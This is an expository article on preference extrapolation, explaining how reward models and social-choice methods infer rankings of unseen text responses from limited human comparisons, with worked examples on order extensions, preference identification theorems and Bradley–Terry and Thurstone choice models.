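# Preference extrapolation: inferring a full ranking of possible text responses from a limited set of judgements

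## The problem: few judgements, unlimited possible texts

Preference extrapolation means using a limited set of human judgements about texts to infer a ranking of all the texts people might have judged. Language model training and social choice theory both depend on it. Developers train language models on people's judgements of model output, but the training requires a judgement of every reply a model might produce, including replies nobody has read. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have begun to design votes in which a language model writes new options during the vote, most of which no voter sees.

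Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies commonly hold tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^200 = 10^1000 possible replies of exactly 200 tokens (about 160 English words), because each position can hold any of the 10^5 tokens. The count is enormous for smaller and larger vocabularies too. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which would give roughly 10^901 and 10^1061 replies.

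Nearly all of these strings are gibberish and don't need to be ranked, but the sensible ones are still too many for people to compare. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^200 sensible 200-token replies; with only two, there would be about 10^60. A million raters who each made one comparison per second for a century would make about 3 × 10^15 comparisons.

People who work on the problem often call the set of texts infinite, or nearly so. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a "practically infinite" set of statements. The number of texts up to any fixed length is finite. Without a length limit, the set is countably infinite, which means that every text has a place in a single endless list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. The difference doesn't matter to a rater, but it matters for some of the mathematics.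 Borda's voting rule, for instance, gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so with infinitely many options a score may be infinite. Chooi and colleagues note that many voting rules become undefined in this way.

### Prompts, responses and preference relations

A prompt is the text that someone gives to a language model, and a response is a text that the model might return. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses an everyday prompt to contrast a blunt style with a warm one: the user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Suppose that a model could return any of these four responses:

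- **A**: "It's a talk, not surgery. Read your slides aloud twice and go to bed."
- **B**: "That sounds stressful, and plenty of good speakers feel the same. Rehearse the opening until it comes easily, leave the rest as notes, and stop work by ten."
- **C**: The same sympathy and advice as B, plus an hour-by-hour plan for the evening, a breathing exercise and a checklist for the morning, 400 words in all.
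- **D**: "Call in sick and let a colleague present."

A rater is a person who supplies judgements about responses. Alice, a rater, makes a comparison when she chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. Her preference relation is the set of all facts of the form "Alice likes y at least as much as z", written y ≽ z. If y ≽ z holds and z ≽ y does not, she strictly prefers y, written y ≻ z. If both hold, the two responses tie.

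Alice's preference relation is complete if it ranks every pair of responses, at least as a tie. It is transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c together imply a ≽ c. Transitivity reduces the number of comparisons needed. Four responses make six pairs, but if Alice reports B ≻ C, C ≻ A and A ≻ D, transitivity implies the other three preferences, and her ranking is B, C, A, D. Even with transitivity, establishing a ranking of n responses without ties takes at least n − 1 comparisons, and n here may be 10^1000.

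A score (economists call it a utility, machine-learning researchers a reward) is a number r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, with higher numbers for better responses. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for B, C, A and D fit Alice's ranking. So do 100, 3, 2 and −7, since a ranking fixes only the order of the numbers. Because there are at most countably many texts, any complete and transitive relation on them can be represented by a score. To construct one, we can list the responses as y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and give each response the sum of 2^(−n) over all the yₙ that it ranks strictly above. The sum never exceeds 1, a better response always gets a larger sum, and tied responses get equal sums.

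Alice may not have such a relation over texts she has never seen, but researchers usually assume she does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), for example, assumes that each rater has a strict and complete ranking of the possible responses, but acknowledges that collecting full rankings of many options is often infeasible.

### What raters can supply

Partial data about Alice's ranking can take several forms, and the forms differ in how much they pin down.

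| Form | A possible answer from Alice | What follows about A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | B over A | The order of one pair out of six |
| Ranking | B, C, A, D | The order of all six pairs |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | B 5, C 4, A 4, D 1 | An order with a possible tie, and a rough idea of the gaps |
| Approval | Thumbs up for B and C, down for A and D | B and C each beat A and D; the order within each group stays open |
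| Free text | "I hate being told it's no big deal" | A mark against A, with a reason that also bears on responses she has not read |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of feedback, including corrections and implicit feedback, which a developer infers from what people do.

Training mostly uses relative judgements. People find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or explain what makes it good. But a comparison doesn't measure absolute quality. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, and both may be wrong. Developers also discard some of the information raters supply. Some interfaces let Alice mark how strongly she prefers B, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but training then commonly keeps only which side she chose. Ratings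 can also lose detail, when developers pair the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one and treat the pair as a comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses ratings and comparisons differently. It fits the score itself to each rating by penalising the squared error, while a comparison constrains only the difference between two scores.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose three requirements for a form of feedback: people should find it natural to give, it should be informative about their values, and developers should be able to train on it. Sorting responses alphabetically would be natural and usable for training, but it wouldn't be informative about people's values. They judged that open-ended comments were natural and informative but that developers couldn't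 train on them, though they suggested that a language model could translate comments into formal preference data.

If Alice were fully rational, choosing between pairs and ordering a whole list would give the same result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) judges this very unlikely in practice, because people's answers change with the order and framing of the options. For example, they tend to favour the first and last items on a list. So the top two rows of the table may not measure the same thing.

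### How training uses the judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure built on such data. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next they collect comparisons across many prompts and fit a reward model, a function that gives any prompt and response a score. They usually fit it on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of choosing one response over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Developers extrapolate when they fit the reward model, and the last step depends entirely on that extrapolation because no rater reads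 the new responses before their scores change the language model. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. These methods also extrapolate, because the adjusted model gives a probability to every possible response.

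*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, June 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a learned preference must generalise. It must extend to new responses, such as a fifth reply that opens with a joke when Alice has compared only A, B, C and D. It must extend to new prompts, so that judgements about replies to a panicking presenter also help with someone who has just failed a driving test or who wants a tax form explained. It must also extend to new people, since Bob will use a product built with the judgements that a company paid Alice to make.

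A reward model that succeeds in one direction may fail in another. For example, it might predict Alice's choices between new replies very well and Bob's badly. In ordinary use, all three problems occur together, when a new person types a new prompt and gets a new reply. The data are also sparse in every direction. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) observe that each rater sees only a small subset of the options and that each option is seen by only a small subset of the raters. They treat each prompt-response pair as one option because the aim is a single function that can score any such pair.

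### From fixed ballots to open-ended text

This problem does not arise in standard voting theory, where the options are few and known in advance, and each voter ranks them all. The task is to combine these complete rankings into a decision. Dai and Fleisig compare RLHF with this setting and find that the goal differs as well as the data, because RLHF needs a score for any option, even an unseen one, rather than a single winner.

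The phrase "extrapolating preferences" comes from the introduction to *Generative Social Choice* (2023), where Fish, Gölz and colleagues name two obstacles to using classical social choice for open-ended questions. The first is "unforeseen alternatives". Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break, so voters could not choose an intermediate arrangement that might have had wider support. The second is "extrapolating preferences". If a process can produce options that nobody foresaw, nobody can have asked voters about them beforehand, so the process needs an estimate of what voters would think of them even to decide which ones are worth writing.

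Earlier research had partly addressed this problem. When options are combinations of known parts, researchers can assume that each voter's preferences have a simple mathematical form and ask voters only for enough information to set its parameters. In work on "virtual democracy", researchers trained models on stakeholders' judgements about autonomous vehicles, food donations and kidney exchange, and used the predicted preferences as votes, but always over a fixed set of options. Fish and colleagues instead let participants state their opinions in their own words and use a language model to predict their view of any statement, including new ones. In their formal model, each person i has a utility function uᵢ over a universe of statements that may be finite or infinite. A discriminative query takes a person i and a statement α and returns uᵢ(α). Their proofs assume perfect answers, and they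 test separately how accurately a language model answers such queries.

The Habermas machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements of a group's common ground, relies heavily on such predictions. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the system samples 16 candidate statements, a model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule selects the predicted winner. The system does this four times, and the members then rank the four winning statements themselves. By then, it has discarded 60 of the 64 candidates based only on predicted rankings.

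Not every decision about open-ended text needs a full ranking. Chooi and colleagues look for a single statement that no coalition of voters has good grounds to block. They treat possible statements as draws from a probability distribution, such as the output of a language model. A coalition with 30% of the voters may block a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that makes up more than 70% + ε of the distribution, where ε is a small tolerance. The number of sampled statements and voter questions needed to find an unblocked statement with high probability grows roughly as 1/ε², however many statements are possible. Real voters can answer all these questions. Relying on human answers alone would be too expensive in RLHF, which needs a verdict on each of the huge number of responses that the language model writes during training.

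### Predicted answers and idealised wishes

"Extrapolation" also has an older and more ambitious meaning in writing on AI. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Fish and colleagues have a different aim. Alice, panicking tonight, would choose B over A, though she might agree that A was the sounder advice if she were calmer and better informed. Preference extrapolation, as the term applies to reward models and discriminative queries, aims to predict the answer she would give if asked tonight.

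Predicting Alice's actual judgements should be kept separate from predicting those of an idealised Alice, partly because only the first is easy to check. A researcher can hold back some of Alice's comparisons, predict them from the rest and count the errors. *From Weights to Words* (2026) aims to learn from a finite collection of labelled choices and predict human judgements on new ones as accurately as possible. Nobody can run the same test on an idealised Alice. Conitzer and colleagues doubt even the more modest idea of correcting people's answers for known biases. It presupposes "true" values behind the answers, which may not correspond to anything real, and the correction could remove valuable information or serve as a pretext for discarding inconvenient feedback.

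Predicting what Alice would say also requires deciding how to ask her. If she orders a list differently from how she chooses between pairs, the answer depends on which method is used.

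## Why judgements alone do not determine the ranking

Suppose Bob compares two pairs of the replies to the panicking presenter. He picks the blunt reply A over the sympathetic B, and the 400-word C over D, which tells the user to call in sick. Four replies can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Half of these rankings put A above B, and half of those put C above D, so six fit his choices: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB and CDAB. A fifth reply, E, that Bob hasn't judged could go in any of five places in each of the six, which makes 30 possible rankings. With a sixth unjudged reply, F, there are 180.

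Bob's choices provide some evidence about some of the pairs he never compared. For example, five of the six orders put A above D. But treating this as odds of five to one assumes that all six orders are equally likely, and nothing Bob did supports that. Even with this assumption, his choices provide no evidence about whether E ranks above F. Swapping E and F in any of the possible orders gives another possible order, so E is above F in 90 of the 180 orders and below it in the other 90. Almost every reply that a language model might write is like E and F, because Bob has never compared it with any other reply.

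### What transitivity settles

Bob's judgements form a partial order, which is a transitive relation that never ranks two things above each other and may leave some pairs unranked. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order extends to a complete ranking that keeps all the original comparisons.

For texts, one can build such a ranking a pair at a time. Start with Bob's judgements and take a pair that they leave open, such as A and C. Put A above C. Transitivity then puts A above D as well, and in general everything at or above A goes above everything at or below C. This can't create a contradiction, because a contradiction would require C to stand above A already, and then the pair would not have been open. Then take the next open pair. Since all texts fit in one endless list, so do all pairs of texts, and the procedure reaches every pair eventually.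 (For sets too large to list, the proof needs the axiom of choice.)

Putting C above A would have worked just as well. As part of the theorem, Dushnik and Miller (1941) state in *Partially Ordered Sets* that for any open pair a and b, one extension has a above b and another has b above a. They deduce that a partial order consists of exactly the judgements on which all its extensions agree. So Bob's comparisons settle a pair if a chain of his choices leads from one reply to the other, and otherwise leave it open.

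Long chains of comparisons settle many pairs, but only a tiny fraction of the total. With m comparisons, transitivity settles at most m(m + 1)/2 pairs, and it reaches that number only if the comparisons form a single chain. A million raters could make 3 × 10^15 comparisons in a century, which would settle about 5 × 10^30 pairs if they formed a single chain. A set of 10^60 sensible replies has about 5 × 10^119 pairs.

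Replacing rankings with scores doesn't help. If we give A, B, C and D any scores that fit Bob's two choices, then add 100 to the scores of C and D, the new scores fit equally well, but C and D now score far above A and B. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on the strength of preferences, concludes from older results on choice models that data of this kind determine scores only up to a shift, and support comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, likewise find that connectivity is one of the factors that determine how much data a learner needs. Nobody has compared E with anything, so a reward model can connect E to the data only through features that E shares with replies that people did compare.

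### Fitting every choice and still being wrong

Szpilrajn's theorem allows any extension, however arbitrary. Requiring similar options to get similar places might rule out the arbitrary ones, and collecting more data might then leave only the true ranking. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) examines whether this works under very favourable conditions. The options fill a continuous space, the person chooses without error, and the experimenter can keep asking questions indefinitely. The paper also assumes continuity, which means that small changes to the options don't overturn a strict preference: if x ≻ y, then x′ ≻ y′ for all x′ close enough to x and all y′ close enough to y.

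In their simplest example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the true preference is that more is better. The experimenter compares fractions strictly between 0 and 1, and the person always picks the larger. After any finite number of comparisons, some continuous preference fits every choice and yet ranks 0 strictly above 1. To construct one, choose a whole number k so large that 1/k is smaller than every number compared so far, and use the score

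u(x) = 2 − 2kx for x up to 1/k, and u(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x from 1/k to 1.

The score falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1. All the compared numbers are above 1/k, where the score rises, so it fits every choice. But it ranks 0 above 1, with scores of 2 and 1. If the smallest number compared is 0.1, k = 20 works. If the experimenter then asks about 0.01, the new choice contradicts this score, but setting k = 200 gives one that fits.

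An infinite set of comparisons would exclude all these scores. If 0 were strictly better than 1, then by continuity every fraction close enough to 0 would be better than every fraction close enough to 1, which contradicts the person's choices among fractions. So the complete infinite data imply that 1 is at least as good as 0, but no finite part of the data does.

The problem goes beyond endpoints that the experimenter forgot to test. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever continuous preference the person has, the experimenter can find a continuous preference that fits every choice perfectly at every stage and still end up, in the limit, with indifference among all options. This holds even if the person can report ties.

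Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in the *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"*, give a construction for the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose that the experimenter has compared all 55 pairs of the eleven numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Each of these numbers gets a score between −1/2 and 1/2 in the correct order, for instance x − 1/2. Between each pair of neighbours, the score has a peak of 1 a third of the way along and a trough of −1 two thirds of the way along, with straight lines joining the points. The resulting zigzag ranks all 55 pairs correctly, but it also ranks 0.033 above 0.967, because 0.033 is at a peak and 0.967 is at a trough.

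With more comparisons, the zigzag's peaks and troughs crowd closer together, until every number has both a peak and a trough right beside it. A preference can be drawn as a region in a square, made up of all the points (x, y) for which x is at least as good as y. For "more is better" this region is a triangle covering half the square, and for total indifference it is the whole square. Two preferences are close if every point of each region lies near some point of the other. The zigzag's region is a pattern of patches spread over the whole square. As the patches get finer, every point of the square has one nearby, so the zigzag approaches total indifference. If the scores of the compared numbers are also squeezed very close to zero, the zigzag's predictions for random untested pairs become about as good as coin flips, even though it contradicts none of the observed choices.

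### Conditions that make the estimates converge

The zigzag is an implausible account of someone's tastes, and Chambers and colleagues set out to specify what has to be assumed to exclude it. Part of the problem is that a forced choice is weak evidence. If Bob must pick one of two replies and picks A, he might still find them equally good. Total indifference therefore fits any set of choices, and only an assumption can exclude it.

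*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021), the published successor to *Preference Identification*, uses an assumption called local strictness. Border and Segal introduced it in 1994, according to *Recovering utility* (2023). A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y (x ≽ y), arbitrarily small changes to the two options can make the first strictly better (x′ ≻ y′). "More is better" is locally strict because, although 0.5 ties with itself, 0.501 beats 0.5. Total indifference fails the condition everywhere. A preference with a plateau also fails, as when someone cares about room temperature but finds everything between 19 and 21 degrees equally good.

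Local strictness alone isn't enough, because each zigzag is locally strict and only their limit fails. The experimenter also needs to choose her estimates from a closed class of preferences, one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The class of all locally strict preferences isn't closed. Smaller classes can be, and Chambers and colleagues identify several:

- Scores whose slope stays between two positive bounds, so that an increase in any quantity always raises the score, but never by too little or too much.
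- Expected-utility preferences over lotteries with a fixed list of prizes. Here the score of a lottery is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the prizes, with weights that aren't all equal.
- Preferences that respect an agreed order of "more is better" and satisfy a mild form of transitivity.

With an agreed order, each comparison settles a whole region of untested pairs. If everyone prefers more fruit to less, and Bob picks 5 apples and 3 pears over 4 apples and 4 pears, then he must also prefer any basket with more than 5 apples and more than 3 pears to any basket with fewer than 4 of each. A zigzag would violate this order wherever it falls.

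The remaining condition is that the options compared must become dense, meaning they eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and each pair of them must be compared at some stage. Without density, some region of the space contains none of the compared options, and for a broad class of preferences, the ranking outside that region does not determine the ranking inside it.

Under these conditions, and some technical ones on the space of options, Chambers and colleagues prove a convergence theorem. After each comparison, the experimenter picks as an estimate any preference in the class that fits all of Bob's choices so far. These estimates converge to a preference in the class, and the limit is the same whichever fitting preferences the experimenter picks. If Bob's choices come from a preference in the class, the limit is that preference.

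The proof works by elimination. The set of preferences that fit the data can only shrink as comparisons accumulate, and because the class is closed, at least one member fits all of them. Suppose that two different members, P and Q, both do. Then for some x and y, P has x ≽ y while Q has y ≻ x. By local strictness, a tiny change to the options makes the preference in P strict, and by continuity the disagreement holds for all options in a small neighbourhood. Since the compared options are dense, some of them lie in that neighbourhood, and the experimenter eventually asks Bob to choose between two on which P and Q disagree strictly. His answer rules out P or Q, so they cannot both fit all the comparisons.

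This argument doesn't use transitivity, so the limit may not be a ranking. Even if every estimate is transitive, ties in the limit may not be. For example, x can tie with y and y with z while x is strictly better than z. Strict preferences stay transitive in the limit, and the slope bounds listed above rule out intransitive ties. Scores are harder to recover than preferences. The scores x and x³ represent the same preference on the numbers from 0 to 1, so an experimenter who alternated between them would have the right preference at every stage, but the scores would never converge.

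The theorem also bears on what it means to prefer one unseen option to another. Some economists think a preference exists inside a person, who consults it when choosing. Others hold that preferences are just choices, so it makes no sense to speak of a preference between options the person never chooses between. Chambers and colleagues have some sympathy with the second view, and suggest that continuity can then define the missing preferences from the choices the person did make. On this reading, Alice's ranking of replies she will never read depends partly on the assumptions used to extend her choices.

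### Noisy choices and the number of comparisons

Raters make mistakes, so often no preference in the class fits every choice. For this case, Chambers and colleagues assume that the experimenter draws pairs of options at random and that the person picks the better option with some probability above 1/2. The probability may vary from pair to pair, and the experimenter doesn't need to know it. Her estimate is the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest observed choices. If one candidate contradicts 12 of Bob's 100 choices and another contradicts 15, she keeps the one with 12. Chambers and colleagues call this the Kemeny-minimising estimator, after John Kemeny's measure of distance between rankings.

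The estimator works because, on any pair that a candidate preference ranks backwards, Bob's choices contradict the candidate more often than they support it. With enough pairs, the true preference has the fewest contradictions, and the estimate converges to it in probability. This requires a closed class of locally strict preferences and random draws that can reach every part of the space and almost never produce a tie. If ties came up regularly, the data would only partly identify the preference.

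How many comparisons this takes depends on how flexible the class is. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a class of preferences, it is the largest number n for which there are n pairs of options such that the class can produce all 2^n possible patterns of answers to them. If there is no largest number, the VC dimension is infinite. The class that contains only "more is better" and "less is better" has VC dimension 1. It can produce both answers on one pair, but only two of the four patterns on two pairs, since the larger number wins in both or in neither. The class of all strict rankings of N responses can produce every pattern of answers on N − 1 pairs that link the responses in a chain. Any N pairs must contain a loop, however, and no ranking can produce answers that go round in a circle. The VC dimension of this class is therefore N − 1, which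 for 10^60 responses is about 10^60.

For a class with finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues prove the bound

N(η, δ) = O( (1 / r(η)²) · ln(1/δ) ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- η (eta) is the largest acceptable distance between the estimated preference and the true one.
- δ (delta) is the acceptable probability of missing that target.
- N(η, δ) is the number of comparisons from which the estimate meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever preference in the class is the true one.
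- r(η) measures how easy it is to tell preferences apart. Take a true preference and a rival at least η away from it, and subtract the share of the person's choices that agree with the rival from the share that agree with the truth. r(η) is the smallest value that this difference can take.
- O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", as η and δ become small. The constant depends on the VC dimension.

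The bound grows slowly as we require more certainty, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm. It grows much faster as the preferences we want to distinguish become more similar, increasing a hundredfold if r(η) falls to a tenth of its value. An explicit version of the bound in their proof also grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension when that is large, so for the class of all strict rankings of 10^60 replies it exceeds 10^60 comparisons.

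The explicit version of the formula is very conservative. For the two-member class above, with an r of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, it gives about 7 million comparisons. An r of 0.1 here means that the person picks the better number 55% of the time, so a simple majority count over about 270 comparisons would identify the right preference with 95% probability. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the required number of comparisons grows than for estimating that number.

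For expected utility with d prizes, the bound becomes a constant times ln(1/δ) divided by η to the power 8(d − 1) + 4k. The number k describes how quickly choices become random as two options approach equal utility. If accuracy exceeds 1/2 by an amount proportional to the gap in utility, k = 1. Halving the acceptable error then multiplies the bound by about a million with three prizes and by about 10^23 with ten. This bound also overstates the number of comparisons needed, because the proof uses only evidence from two small regions of the space, and a weighted sum usually takes far fewer comparisons to learn. But expected utility is a very restrictive assumption, since d numbers describe the whole preference.

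### Applying the conditions to text

The convergence theorem requires a space in which options have arbitrarily close neighbours. Strings of characters do not naturally have such neighbours. If we measure distance by the number of edits needed to turn one string into another, different strings are always at least one edit apart, so each string is what mathematicians call an isolated point.

If every string is isolated, no complete preference over strings is locally strict. Completeness requires x ≽ x for every string x. Local strictness then requires strings x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x, with x′ ≻ y′. But the only string close enough to x is x itself, so x would have to be strictly better than itself. The continuity condition excludes no preferences, because every preference over isolated points is continuous. The density condition would require the experimenter to include every possible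 text in her comparisons, because a set of isolated strings is dense only if it contains every string.

To use the theorem, someone has to place the texts in a continuous space, for example using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. The preference then covers every point in that space, including points that correspond to no text. It must also be continuous in that space, which may be a poor assumption about what people want if the space puts "take the pills with food" next to "take the pills without food".

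People's preferences may not be locally strict either. Alice may not care whether C's checklist has six items or seven, or which of a thousand paraphrases of B she receives, in which case her preference would have plateaus. If an interface forces her to choose, she will still pick one, and a reward model may then learn a distinction that doesn't matter to her.

Text also lacks an order in which everyone agrees that more is better. Chambers and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on school places, where such an order would require all families to rank the schools alike. Length doesn't provide one for replies, because Alice prefers B to the longer C, and sympathy doesn't either, because Bob prefers A to the more sympathetic B. Correct spelling is a better candidate, because hardly anyone prefers a reply with a typo to the same reply without it. But the result from Chambers and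 colleagues requires every option to have slightly better and slightly worse options arbitrarily close to it, and no reply is spelled better than one without errors.

Finally, real samples are never dense. An approximate answer needs only a coarse covering of the space, but even that takes too many texts when the space has many dimensions. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, placing a compared text within 0.1 of every point on every coordinate takes 5^d texts in d dimensions. That is about 10 million texts for d = 10 and about 10^70 for d = 100, and embeddings commonly have several hundred dimensions. Fewer texts could be enough if meaningful texts fill only a small part of the space, or if people's judgements depend on only a few of its directions. Both may well be true, but they are further assumptions about texts and people.

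Strong assumptions can make up for missing comparisons. Chambers and colleagues observe that under expected utility, comparisons among lotteries in one small region of the space are enough to determine the preference everywhere, because a weighted sum has the same weights everywhere. The same holds for a reward model that computes a weighted sum of features. But if the true preference isn't a weighted sum, the model may fit well where people made comparisons and fail elsewhere, with no sign of the failure in the data.

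Developers can use a reward model without proof that it has found the true ranking, as long as it is right most of the time. They can check this on comparisons kept out of training. If a model is fixed in advance and predicts 75% of 1,000 held-out comparisons correctly, its accuracy on new comparisons from the same source lies within about 3 percentage points of that figure with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't depend on continuity, transitivity or the form of the preference, and the test would expose the zigzag. But the new comparisons must come from the same source as the held-out ones, and the result is an average over that source, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will judge any particular reply correctly.

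Bob's two choices show how much the ranking depends on the features a model uses. Suppose one model gives a reply two points for advising the user to give the talk and subtracts one point for sympathy. A scores 2, B and C score 1, and D scores 0, which fits both choices. A second model gives one point per hundred words and subtracts two points for sympathy. C then scores 2, A and D score a little above 0, and B scores well below 0, which also fits both choices. Now suppose an unjudged reply, E, is a 300-word plan for calling in sick, with no sympathy. The first model gives E a score of 0, tied for last with D, while the second gives it 3 and ranks it first. Bob's choice between A and E would count against one of the models, but both also rank replies he will never be asked to judge.

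## Turning choices into scores

Both models of Bob's choices give each reply a number and rank replies by it. The ranking must therefore be complete and transitive, but scoring adds no other restriction, since scores can represent any such ranking of texts.

A complete and transitive preference over a continuum of responses may have no score that represents it. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954 with lexicographic preferences, in which one quality decides and another only breaks exact ties. Suppose Alice always prefers the more accurate reply, and considers warmth only when two replies are equally accurate. Accuracy can be any real number from 0 to 1, and warmth is either 1 or 2. If a score u represented her preference, u(a, 2) would exceed u(a, 1) at each accuracy level a, leaving a gap between the two numbers. At any higher level b, both scores would be above both scores at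 a, so gaps at different levels could not overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number from 0 to 1. This is impossible because the fractions are countable and the real numbers from 0 to 1 are not.

Real texts are countable, so a score can represent even this Alice's preference over them. But reward models usually compute a text's score as a continuous function of its embedding. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* shows that a continuous score can represent only a continuous preference, and Alice's isn't continuous. She prefers a cold reply to a warm one with accuracy 0.8 if the cold reply has even slightly higher accuracy, such as 0.80001, but switches to the warm one if their accuracies are equal. The continuous score 100 × accuracy + warmth still comes close, ranking every pair correctly unless the accuracies are unequal but within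 0.01 of each other.

### A score plus noise

If we ask Bob the same question on ten evenings, he may pick A over B eight times and B over A twice, whereas a score alone predicts the same answer every time. Random utility models account for this variation by adding noise. On each occasion, the appeal of a reply y to Bob is r(y) + ε(y), where r(y) is its fixed score and ε(y) is a random number, and he picks the reply with the higher total. The noise may stand for mood or inattention. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, instead interpret the randomness as coming from which rater is drawn, with each rater having fixed biases, so the score summarises many people.

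The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Let d = r(y) − r(z). Bob picks y if ε(z) is less than ε(y) + d. For each possible value t of ε(y), we multiply its density by the probability that ε(z) is below t + d, and then integrate:

P(y over z) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) · exp(−e^(−(t + d))) dt

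Substituting s = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) for s from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function σ(d). The model also has a form with positive strengths p, which Lambert relates to scores by p = e^r. The probability is then p(y)/(p(y) + p(z)), so the odds of y against z are the ratio of their strengths.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The probability is then Φ(d), the share of a standard normal distribution below d, if we measure d in standard deviations of the difference between the two noise terms. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic form became popular because it fitted data better and was mathematically convenient.

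Either model can extrapolate to a pair that nobody has compared. Suppose Bob picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, but has never compared A with C. Under Bradley–Terry, A is 4 times as strong as B and B is 4 times as strong as C, so A is 16 times as strong as C. Bob should therefore pick A over C with probability 16/17, or 94.1%. Under Thurstone's model, 80% corresponds to a difference in score of 0.842. The difference between A and C is twice that, or 1.683, so Bob should pick A with probability Φ(1.683), or 95.4%.

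The table adds a longer chain, in which Bob also picks C over D 80% of the time, and a third kind of noise, the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often.

| Noise | A over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Cauchy | 88.9% | 92.4% |

All three fit Bob's 80% figures perfectly. It would take roughly 2,500 direct comparisons of A and C to tell 94.1% from 95.4%, so the choice between the two standard models hardly matters for short chains. It matters more for rare upsets, since Bradley–Terry predicts that Bob will pick D over A 1.5% of the time, more than twice as often as Thurstone's model does.

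### Fitting the scores

To estimate scores, developers look for the ones that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, each choice adds

log(1 + e^(−d))

to the sum, where d is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one. This is the logistic loss. A choice between replies with equal scores adds 0.69. It adds 0.13 if the chosen reply scored 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower. Each choice pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(d), the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so surprising choices have the most influence. If Bob picks A over B eight times out of ten, eight pushes in one direction balance two in the other when σ(d) = 0.8, which puts A ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39.

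The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of several replies. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which Bob picks the best of all the replies, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to the strengths. With strengths of 16, 4 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking ABC has probability 16/21 × 4/5, or about 61%. If Bob orders the replies by score plus Gumbel noise, his rankings also follow this model.

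Developers often split a ranking into pairs instead, as Halpern and colleagues note. The ranking ABC becomes three comparisons, which the logistic loss treats as independent. This is only an approximation, because a ranking never contains a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, while three independent choices with these strengths would produce one 7.5% of the time.

### What the choices determine

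*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding a different constant to the reply scores for each prompt doesn't change any Bradley–Terry probability. If every reply to the panicking presenter gains 5 points and every reply to someone with a tax form loses 3, the predicted choices stay the same. So a reply to the presenter that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a reply about tax that scores 1. A developer who blocks all replies with negative scores relies on a zero point that the comparisons don't determine.

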